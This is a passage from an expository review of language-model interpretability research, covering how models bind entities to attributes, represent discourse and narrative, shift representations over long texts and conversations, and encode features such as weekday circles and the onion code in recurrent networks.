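| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second prompt and copied the activation at its last token into the first run, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the copied activation encodes "the second group", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "the group with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it encodes a pointer to the answer's own token, "pie", the model should answer "pie", wherever that word occurs in the first list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

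A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer the question "Who loves tea?" because a token's activation can't depend on later tokens. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves, and the model can't find him by searching that activation for "tea".

Copying the word "pie" itself would also produce the answer "pie", so the researchers repeated the test with "cod", a food absent from the first list. If the copied activation already contained the answer, the model should have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to because "cod" wasn't in the first list.

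All three mechanisms turned up in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position dominated for the first and last groups, but in the middle of a 20-group list it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others were near misses, from groups close to the one that position indicated. To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group *i* a score:

score(*i*) = (bell curve centred on the positional group) + (bonus if *i* is the lexical group) + (bonus if *i* is the reflexive group)

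They fitted the width of the curve and the sizes of the bonuses, then compared the predicted probabilities with the model's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The mixture scored 0.95 on average, and a rule that always picks the exact positional group scored 0.44. Spreading the probability evenly over all the groups scores 0.50, so the exact rule scores low mainly because it puts too much probability on one group, and the gap between it and the mixture understates the importance of position. A bell curve without the two bonuses scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for.

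Positional information becomes even less precise in long texts. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, almost none remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. This may partly explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

### A grid of entities and relations

In all these texts, each entity has one relation to each attribute. But in real discourse, a product might come from one country, be sold in another and be banned in a third. A single number for the product can't distinguish the three countries. A later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), proposes that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation.

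A discourse can be described as a set of triples of the form (entity index, relation index, attribute). In the opening example, Australia belongs to the first object under the first relation, which gives (1, 1, Australia). The brush is the second object and "designed in" is the second relation, so the brush being designed in France becomes (2, 2, France). The triples replace the words for objects and relations with their order of introduction.

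To look for these indices, Dai and colleagues generated stories in five domains, such as products and their associated countries, or people and the cities in their lives. Each standard story has three entities, four relations and twelve attributes, and a language model rewrote each one as a short narrative. The researchers then recorded the activation vector at every attribute in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, about halfway through the network. They fitted a regression that predicts both indices from the few directions along which the activations and the indices vary together most strongly.

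Two to five directions in the 4,096-dimensional space were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted along the top two directions, with the entity index increasing one way and the relation index another. The results were clearest in layers 10 to 20, and Qwen3-8B had a similar grid.

The regression also worked when the researchers replaced the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced ones such as 1, 3, 9, 27. They conclude that the model encodes the order of the cells rather than particular numbers. Four points on one straight line couldn't fit both sets of labels, so each index probably varies along more than one direction.

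### One retrieval, step by step

One story includes these facts about where two people were born and where they live now:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The question has the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer it, the model has to work out that Sean lives in Perm and apply the same relation to Jose. If the prompt were "Jose is now living in", the model could answer by finding the same phrase in the story.

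According to Dai and colleagues, "Perm" supplies relation index 2 and "Jose" supplies entity index 2. The model combines these indices at the last token of the question, which then encodes the cell (2, 2). It retrieves the attribute in that cell from the story and answers "Berlin". If the question had used "Phoenix" instead of "Perm", the relation index would have been 1 and the answer "Austin".

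If the account is right, shifting the relation index of the Phoenix question from 1 to 2 should move the model from "Austin" towards "Berlin". The researchers made such shifts by adding the average difference between neighbouring indices. They shifted the relation index at the example attribute, the entity index at the name in the question, and either index at the last token. In each case, the original answer's score fell and the predicted answer's score rose.

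They also moved the attributes in the story around the plane of the top two directions, testing 10,000 locations. Each attribute's score was highest in one region and fell smoothly outside it, so the plane divides into cells. The plots for certain domains lacked cells for some attributes, apparently because two dimensions are too few to separate all the attributes.

As a control, Dai and colleagues moved the activations increasingly far along the grid's directions, and then by the same coordinates along random directions. Accuracy dropped sharply with the grid's directions and hardly at all with the random ones. This shows that the model relies on the grid's directions, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them for binding. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few random directions will barely overlap with anything the model needs, so almost any important subspace would pass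 this test. The shifts between cells are better evidence for binding because they change the answer in a predicted way.

### Is the grid more than word order?

Dai and colleagues tested whether the grid only reflects how far into the story each attribute comes. They changed the order of the facts about the second and third entities, or left some out, while each relation kept the index from its first mention. A regression trained on the altered stories still predicted the indices in the original ones with an R² of about 0.8, and vice versa. They also wrote stories in 13 patterns in which the entities have different sets of relations, and regressions fitted to these patterns had an R² of about 0.95. The indices remained readable even when a story switched back and forth between entities, so the grid isn't just a count of words or facts.

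It is less clear that the relation axis is an index. The stories in each domain introduce the relations in a fixed order, so for products, relation 2 always means "designed in". A regression could therefore predict the index from the relation's meaning, even if the model doesn't number relations. The reordered stories don't rule this out because each relation keeps its number. In the study, when a character hates one job and dislikes another, the two jobs also lie close together in the grid's subspace, which points towards meaning. Stories that introduce the same relations in different orders would separate the two explanations. The evidence for an entity index is stronger, since a boot can be the first product in one story and the third in another.

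An abstract index should also work across domains, but a regression trained on one domain often did poorly on another. Dai and colleagues improved the results by adding a vector that moves activations from one domain to the other. However, they calculated a separate vector for each cell, so choosing the right vector requires knowing the cell, which the regression is supposed to find. For some pairs of domains, the vector alone predicted the indices better than the unmodified activation did.

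The method may still be useful for checking what a model represents about a text. In one test text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The text then describes the person in Singapore as male and the one in Canada as female. When researchers asked a model for the CEO's gender in texts like this, which go against a stereotype, it was right only about 56% of the time. Dai and colleagues read the entity index from the activation at "female" and found the right person in 94% of cases, so the activations often contained the correct binding even when the model's answer was wrong. On real documents, though, they recovered the indices well only when a document resembled those used for training.

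### Fillers and roles

Feng and Steinhardt's tags can be attached by addition because each country has its own activation vector. Addition isn't enough if the model has to summarise a whole sentence in one vector, as it seems to do at a full stop. The tagged vectors for France and Thailand add up to the same total of contents and tags whichever tag went with which country.

Multiplication solves the problem. Paul Smolensky proposed a scheme of this kind in 1990, in which each piece of content is a filler and each place in the structure is a role. For the opening example, let the fillers be Australia = (1, 2) and France = (3, 1), and let the roles be table = (1, 0) and brush = (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of its role gives a small grid of numbers, and adding the grids for the two pairs gives

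| | table | brush |
|---|---|---|
| first entry | 1 | 3 |
| second entry | 2 | 1 |

The grid's columns are the vectors for Australia and France. Swapping the countries swaps the columns, but the plain sum of the fillers is (4, 3) either way. Multiplying the grid by the brush's role, (0, 1), gives (3, 1), the vector for France, which is where the brush comes from. When the roles are not at right angles, recovering the country requires multiplying by a slightly different vector.

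Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether activations have this form. They began with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced each network's summary of the sequence with a reconstruction from fillers (the numbers) and roles (their positions), the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For language models, they used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with the words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. The reconstructions accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the activations at the full stop in three language models, and more than 90% in models designed to turn whole texts into vectors.

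Zhang and McCoy also used the scheme to predict the result of activation patching. Normally, changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" requires activations from a second run of the model. They instead calculated the change from the two fillers and the subject role. Across layers and tokens, the calculated patches had almost exactly the same effects as the real ones, with correlations above 0.999.

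This agreement doesn't show that the model reuses one representation of "actor" for both subjects and objects. The test sentences contain 82 different words, and the reconstruction for the patching test gives each word a vector of 128 numbers. That is enough room to assign unrelated directions to "actor as subject" and "actor as object", and the patches would work just as well. A better test is whether a reconstruction trained on "actor" only as a subject can predict the activation for "actor" as an object. Zhang and McCoy report success in an exploratory experiment of this type, which left some combinations of words and roles out of the training data. All the sentences have the same simple structure, so it is unclear how the scheme would handle nested clauses.

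The grid fits this description too. In the story about Sean and Jose, each city is a filler and its cell is its role. In the grid, each role also has two parts, one for the person and one for the relation.

### Cause, contrast and other links between sentences

A discourse also has relations between whole statements. "Bob is hungry, so" leads naturally to "he goes to the canteen", while "Bob is hungry, but" leads to "the canteen is closed". *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) studies how GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, selects between such endings across 13 relations, including cause, contrast and order in time.

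This study looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers that together produce some behavior. Finding a circuit shows which route the information takes but not how the activations encode it, so the study doesn't show whether a relation such as "cause" or "contrast" has its own direction.

To find the circuits, Miao and Kan ran the model on the "so" and "but" versions of a prompt. They estimated how much each connection would push the answer back towards the "so" ending if its activations in the "but" run were replaced with those from the "so" run. Restoring about 200 of the most important connections, roughly 0.2% of the total, recovered about 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing, and a circuit for a simpler task, working out which of two people receives something,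 levelled off at around 50%.

The circuits for any two relations typically shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. The circuits also worked on texts that linguists had annotated under other theories of discourse, though less well on chat messages from players of a board game.

The 90% figure is relative to GPT-2 medium, which was right only about 80% of the time on this task even after training on similar examples. Before that training, it was close to guessing. The task may also be easier than it looks, because a language model wrote the alternative endings and was told to use negation or other signs of contrast after words like "but". GPT-2 could therefore do fairly well by linking "but" with negative endings, without working out how hunger relates to canteens.

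### Components that respond to stories

Literary scholars use the term narrativity for how much a passage resembles a story. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of three models that respond to it. They rated short passages from 1 to 5 on how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another and how vividly the text builds a world, and averaged the three ratings. They selected the attention heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features whose activity correlated with this average at 0.5 or above.

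Switching off the selected features made the models worse at predicting text, and the damage was greater for more story-like passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between damage and narrativity was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random sets of features. The correlation was weaker for neurons (0.65) and attention heads (0.27). Removing the features also made the larger models worse at choosing the right ending for a story, but had less effect on their answers to science questions.

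Some of these features may respond to style more than to narrative. One of the Gemma-2-2B features most correlated with narrativity (0.86) has the automatic description "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories tend to have shorter sentences than encyclopedia articles, so a feature that responds to full stops could partly separate the two. When Liu and colleagues compared passages within a single genre, the correlations fell to 0.34–0.45 for historical texts and 0.10–0.21 for fables, although fables vary little in narrativity. These measurements average over a whole passage, so they don't show how activations change between one event in a story and the next.

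## What happens to the representations as a text or conversation goes on?

Most of the experiments so far took activations from short texts, such as a single statement or a question about a few people. But people use language models on long documents and conversations, where a direction is useful only if it keeps its meaning throughout. Recent work shows that activations change systematically as a text goes on, and that a direction for factuality can reverse.

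### How much of an activation comes from earlier text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a weighted sum of the activation vectors at 500 earlier tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the vector at the current token. They also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension at each position, roughly the number of independent ways they vary from text to text, and found that it rose steadily along the text. This makes sense because the activation at the hundredth token of a story can reflect characters, a setting and events that had barely begun to appear by the second token.

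Part of the 80% has little to do with the particular passage, because even 500 unrelated vectors can account for a lot. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of another random vector. Real activations vary along far fewer dimensions, so even activations from an unrelated text would probably account for more.

A standard sparse autoencoder takes no account of earlier text. Its loss adds up one term per token, and each term depends on that token alone. Lubana and colleagues show what this implies by treating the loss as a probability calculation. Minimising the error plus the penalty is the same as finding the most probable feature strengths, given a prior assumption about which strengths are likely. Because the penalties add up over tokens, the prior probabilities multiply:

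P(features at tokens 1 to *T*) = P(features at token 1) × … × P(features at token *T*)

Probabilities multiply like this only for independent events, such as separate coin tosses. Using the autoencoder therefore means assuming that a feature for Harry Potter is no more likely to be active at one token if it was active at the token before. It also means assuming that about as many features are active at the start of a text as at the end.

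Under this assumption, a feature can still stay active through a whole passage, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an accurate autoencoder has too tight a limit on active features, it must sometimes assign different sets of features to almost identical activations.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at token *t* into two parts:

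*x*ₜ = D*p*ₜ + D*n*ₜ

D contains the feature directions, and *p*ₜ and *n*ₜ are two lists of feature strengths. The predictable list, *p*ₜ, is a weighted average of features from earlier tokens, with weights that come from an attention layer. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then describes whatever is left, which gives the novel list, *n*ₜ. Training minimises

|*x*ₜ − D(*p*ₜ + *n*ₜ)|² + λ × (penalty on *n*ₜ)

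The penalty for active features applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part can grow with the text. The word "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the attention layer uses the current activation to set the weights on the earlier ones.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73–79% of the variance in the activations, about the same as the best standard autoencoders. To find out what each part captures, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing components, much as one might separate the bass in a recording from the treble. They then measured how far each set of features agrees with each component about which tokens are similar, where 1 is perfect agreement:

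| | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard autoencoders therefore capture more of what changes quickly. The 0.75 for the predictable part is less informative, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the model represents.

A more demanding test used 50 stories that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while standard features showed little similarity in either case. In a separate set of simple stories, clustering the predictable parts roughly recovered the sequence of events, but clustering standard features mostly grouped tokens by word, such as all the instances of "and". However, tokens from the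 same event also tend to be close together in the text, and averages over nearly the same earlier tokens will be similar whether or not events matter. Comparing pairs within an event to equally distant pairs across a boundary would show how much the events themselves matter.

The last test used 50 garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", the verb is "man", though most people first read "the old man" as a phrase. Each sentence had an unambiguous control, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues measured how similar the average features of the subject, verb and object were to one another. For the predictable part, these similarities were nearly the same in both versions, but for standard features they differed a lot. They conclude that the predictable part reflects the correct reading.

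This claim seems too strong. The activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat", which comes later, so it can't reflect how the ambiguity is resolved. Also, the predictable part at "man" consists of features from the few tokens before it, so it should resemble the subject in both versions, whether or not the model has parsed the sentence.

The method also has limits in late layers. About 80% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part came to account for most of the representation. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token, in which case standard autoencoders may suit those layers better.

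### Features for topic and features for grammar

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a similar observation about language. The topic of a passage usually stays the same from one word to the next, but the part of speech doesn't. They reserve 20% of an autoencoder's features for high-level information and add a term to the loss that encourages those features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens:

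−log(*e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + *e*ʳ + …))

Here *s* is the similarity between a token's high-level features and those of the token before it. The other exponents, *r* and so on, are its similarities to tokens from other texts. With one other text, if *s* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1, the term is 0.37. If the high-level features were the same for every token, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69, so the autoencoder can't succeed by keeping them constant.

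Bhalla and colleagues tested the new autoencoders on exam questions. They trained probes on the features to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new autoencoders did much better than standard ones on the first two and about as well on the third, and they reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features changed less from token to token than those of a comparable autoencoder (0.10 against 0.15 on a measure of abruptness), but the remaining features changed more. The average over all features barely changed, so the training seems mainly to separate features that change slowly from those that change quickly.

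When the researchers joined unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, different features became active when one text ended and the next began. Some stayed active into the following text, possibly because the model was still carrying information from the previous one. The high-level features were also better for steering. They changed the content of the output while keeping it coherent, whereas strong steering with standard features often made the model repeat words.

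Temporal Feature Analysis needs the earlier activations to compute the predictable part, but the temporal autoencoder uses neighbouring tokens only during training. Once trained, it computes its features from one activation at a time. These features still identify the subject, which shows that single activations contain information about the topic of the passage, even at tokens like "the".

### How much of the coming text can be read in advance?

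Activations also contain some information about text that the model hasn't written yet. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the next paragraph from the activations at a single token, the paragraph break before it, in Llama-3.2-3B. One method copies these activations into a fresh run of the model with no other text and lets it continue. The other uses a linear map to turn them into a vector from which a separate network can produce text. A third network then measured how similar the results were to the real paragraph:

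| What the guess is based on | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| A paragraph break alone | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| The first 5 tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations with a linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break are thus about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens, and they mostly reveal the topic. With the linear map, 76% of the guesses were at least in a related field, but only 3% matched the real paragraph in more than basic details. With copied activations, fewer guesses were at least in a related field (43%), but more matched beyond basic details (15%). An attempt to read the outline of a whole document from the end of the prompt recovered little beyond its general subject.

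Some of this may be a summary of earlier text instead of a plan, since consecutive paragraphs usually share a topic. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Guesses from tokens just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems not to prepare the new topic until it reaches the break.

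But the test could easily miss earlier preparation. A model that resumes in the middle of a paragraph normally finishes that paragraph first, even if its activations already contain the next topic. The planned rhyme that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited shows that a model can prepare at least a single word ahead of time.

### Maps learned from the text alone

Context can also rearrange concepts that the model already has. *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025; not the Park who studied grammatical directions) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a square grid. Llama-3.1-8B was given a list of words made by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, which the prompt did not mention. After enough steps, the averages of each word's recent activations formed the grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

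To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the averages *h* of words that are neighbours on the grid:

*E* = sum over neighbouring words *i* and *j* of |*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*|²

*E* fell as the list got longer, and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. Park and colleagues suggest that the model is in effect minimising *E*, and prove that if it were, the averages would form the kind of map they observed.

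Prior knowledge persists through this process. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled circle, the ordinary weekly circle still occupied the two main directions, and the scrambled one appeared in the next two. The model nevertheless learned to follow the scrambled order.

A simpler mechanism might also produce the grid. If attention mixes a little of the previous word's vector into each word's own, the vectors of words that often follow each other will move closer together without any part of the model inferring a grid. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs in one text. It reports that the model's accuracy depended on the graphs' structure in a way it wouldn't if the model only counted which word follows which.

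It is less clear whether models can use these maps. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the geometry in four open models. The models continued the walk reliably when it was part of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though the map in their activations was just as good.

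In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The activations for the examples also encoded the map less accurately than those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that a researcher can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task. They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, which did better when the words lay along a line but still failed on grids.

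### Context moves each word differently

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured the effect of context on about 1,000 ordinary words in 23 models. They put each word into a neutral sentence and into five others that emphasise something, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they calculated

displacement = activation in the new sentence − activation in the neutral sentence

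The displacement varied from word to word, so context did not simply add a fixed vector for "feelings". The main direction of variation among the displacements explained only 7–15% of their variance. The differences were partly systematic. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close relatives in meaning moved less, although these correlations were modest (between −0.2 and −0.4).

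Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates, but a shared direction still seems to matter a good deal in their data. A typical displacement was about 38–50° away from the average one, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. A fixed vector would therefore capture roughly half of the squared length of a typical displacement, which helps explain why steering with one vector often works but imperfectly.

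The pattern also holds across models. To predict how a word moves in one model, the researchers averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that move similarly in a second model. These predictions were clearly better than predictions made with shuffled weights. The contexts were single English sentences, so the study doesn't show how words move over a long text.

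### When the factuality direction reverses

If context can move words, it might also change what a position along a direction means. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model. They used yes–no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and followed each one with "Yes" in one run and "No" in another. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer to predict whether it was true. To summarise the probe's performance on new questions, they calculated

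margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means the probe tends to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

The first test used a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two absurd answers. This exchange made the margin negative on unrelated science questions. The model's accuracy on general facts also fell from 99% to 12%, so the direction may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. To find a more robust direction, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, and labelled the answers by their actual truth in both cases.

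They then put longer conversations from other sources before the questions, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general facts after both conversations, but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

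| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The chakra result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness. A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect to the replayed ones. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method for finding truth, did even worse, and after a long conversation its probes often scored below chance even on general facts.

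Openly fictional stories had much less effect than the conversations. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the sun hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed the margin somewhat more.

The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that normally pushes the model towards "Yes". After the chakra conversation, steering along this direction made "No" more likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it worked as usual. The main experiments used a different direction, and the study didn't test that one's causal role.

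### Belief, role or mislabelled direction?

It would be odd to say that the conversation changed what the model believes, even though its answers and activations changed together, because the change is very easy to undo. When Gemma processed a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the chatbot criticises its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back.

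Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model is playing a role and its activations reflect whatever suits that role. This would explain why stories have little effect, because the chatbot answers as itself again after telling one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also provides evidence that models can represent a role's opinions separately from the truth. It trained a probe to distinguish claims that people in a past era believed from ones that were false for that era. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to that of an ordinary truth probe.

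Another possibility is that the direction never represented factuality. A helpful chatbot usually gives the true answer to general questions, so a probe trained only on such cases can't distinguish the true answer from the one the chatbot would give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this objection to truth probes and recommends training them on honest and deceptive contexts together. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the output of a probe trained on the first turn of a dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B, and not retrained afterwards, tracked the answer that the model kept.

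Training on opposite day answers the simplest version of this objection, but the new direction could still track what the current speaker would sincerely claim. On opposite day, the chatbot gives false answers as part of a game, so its sincere view is still the true one. In the chakra conversation, it presents false claims as sincere. A direction for sincere claims would still separate true from false on opposite day but reverse in the chakra conversation, as the new direction did. If this is right, the direction tracked a role's sincere claims all along, which looked like factuality because the usual role is truthful, and the last two interpretations largely agree.

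Either way, a lie detector based on this direction would label the chatbot's claims about chakras as true. The model may still represent which claims are actually true, because reversing the answers of a probe that is reliably wrong would make them right. To find out whether a more stable truth direction exists, researchers could train a probe on many such conversations, using both general questions and questions about each conversation's topic, and test it on a conversation on a new topic. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations, partly because each one needs its own set of questions.

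## When is a single direction not enough?

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all or nearly all features are directions. Whether something is a counterexample depends on what "direction" is supposed to rule out. The simplest claim is that each feature has one direction, so its values lie along a line, like temperatures on a thermometer. A looser claim gives each feature its own flat subspace, which may have several dimensions, as a position on a map needs two. A separate claim is about how the values are arranged inside that subspace. They may lie on a manifold, meaning a curve or curved surface, with almost no activations in the space around it. For example, the hours on a clock lie in a plane, but only around the rim of the face, and the centre doesn't correspond to any time.

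A manifold always lies in some flat space. Finding one therefore contradicts the one-direction claim but not, by itself, the flat-subspace claim.

### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group, and months and years of the 20th century did the same in others. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

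The order is the surprising part, as Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues. Superposition explains why directions overlap at all, since there are more features than dimensions. It gives no reason for Monday to be closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. (The statistics of ordinary text do offer one.)

A two-dimensional plot could still show two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of its space splits it into parts that are either independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog.

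Seven evenly spaced points on a circle, one for each day of the week, can't be split into independent coordinates or into a separate direction for each day. If Monday is at (1, 0), a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them so. If each day had its own direction, the other six days would all have a value of zero along Monday's direction. Those six points would then lie on a straight line, but no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points. Four seasons evenly spaced on a circle could be split, because they form a square, and two independent yes–no features produce the same square.

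Real activations are scattered, so Engels and colleagues scored each group on a continuous scale. They rotated the axes to make the two coordinates as independent as possible, then measured how well one could still be predicted from the other. They also measured how many points fit into a narrow band. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three calendar circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

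Questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it also has the circles.

The intervention worked on the activation at the name of the day. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle, with day number *a* at

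(cos(2π*a*/7), sin(2π*a*/7))

They then replaced the activation's coordinates in this plane with those of a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. The plane therefore contains nearly all the information the model uses about the day, although the experiment doesn't show how the model adds two to it.

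There is less evidence that the curve itself matters. When the researchers placed the activation at points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. But later layers might score the point against seven fixed directions, one for each day. Moving the point outwards would multiply all seven scores by the same amount, so the answer would still depend only on the angle. Better evidence for a continuous circle is that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

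### Can a circle be linear?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly. He considers linear behavior more important. It means that features combine by addition, and that making a feature stronger lengthens its vector without changing its direction.

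If the days of the week are arranged in a circle, their vectors can still be scaled to represent intensity and added to vectors for other features. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), and a fainter Tuesday could be at (0.31, 0.39), on the same ray from the centre. Each day has its own direction, so a probe for Tuesday still works. There are also infinitely many directions between the days, none of them special.

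Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. The circles refute the one-direction claim but are consistent with the flat-subspace claim. Any curve fits into a flat subspace with enough dimensions, so the flat-subspace claim is informative only if the subspace has few dimensions and other features mostly lie outside it.

### The onion code

Small recurrent networks provide a more serious counterexample. These networks process a sequence one token at a time and store information about it in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat it.

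If each position in the sequence has its own subspace, swapping that subspace between two runs should change only the symbol at that position. The researchers searched for such subspaces, then for subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring symbols, and finally tried an intervention based on length. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the predicted sequence:

| Intervention | 64 entries in the vector | 256 entries | 1,024 entries |
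|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the subspace for one position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Swap the subspaces for pairs | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Add a rescaled symbol vector | 87% | 91% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the length of its vector gives its position. Suppose *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (0, 1), and the network stores the second symbol at a tenth of the length of the first. The four possible sequences are then

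*bb* = (0, 1.1), *ba* = (0.1, 1), *ab* = (1, 0.1), *aa* = (1.1, 0)

These points lie on one straight line, in this order. A threshold halfway along it separates the two values of the first symbol. The second symbol alternates along the line, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, so no linear probe can read it. To read it, the network has to output the first symbol, subtract it and read what remains, which is why Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion. The code saves space because it needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols at nine positions, instead of the 270 needed to give each symbol a separate direction at each position.

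The rescaling intervention also works in the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't show which code a network uses. The argument therefore depends on the failure to find subspaces in the small networks. To check that the search can work at that size, Csordás and colleagues ran it on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input, and found the subspaces.

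The onion code is a counterexample to both the one-direction and the flat-subspace claims, since all the positions share one space. It also violates Olah's condition on strength, because shrinking the vector for *a* in first place to a tenth of its length gives an *a* in second place rather than a fainter *a* in first place.

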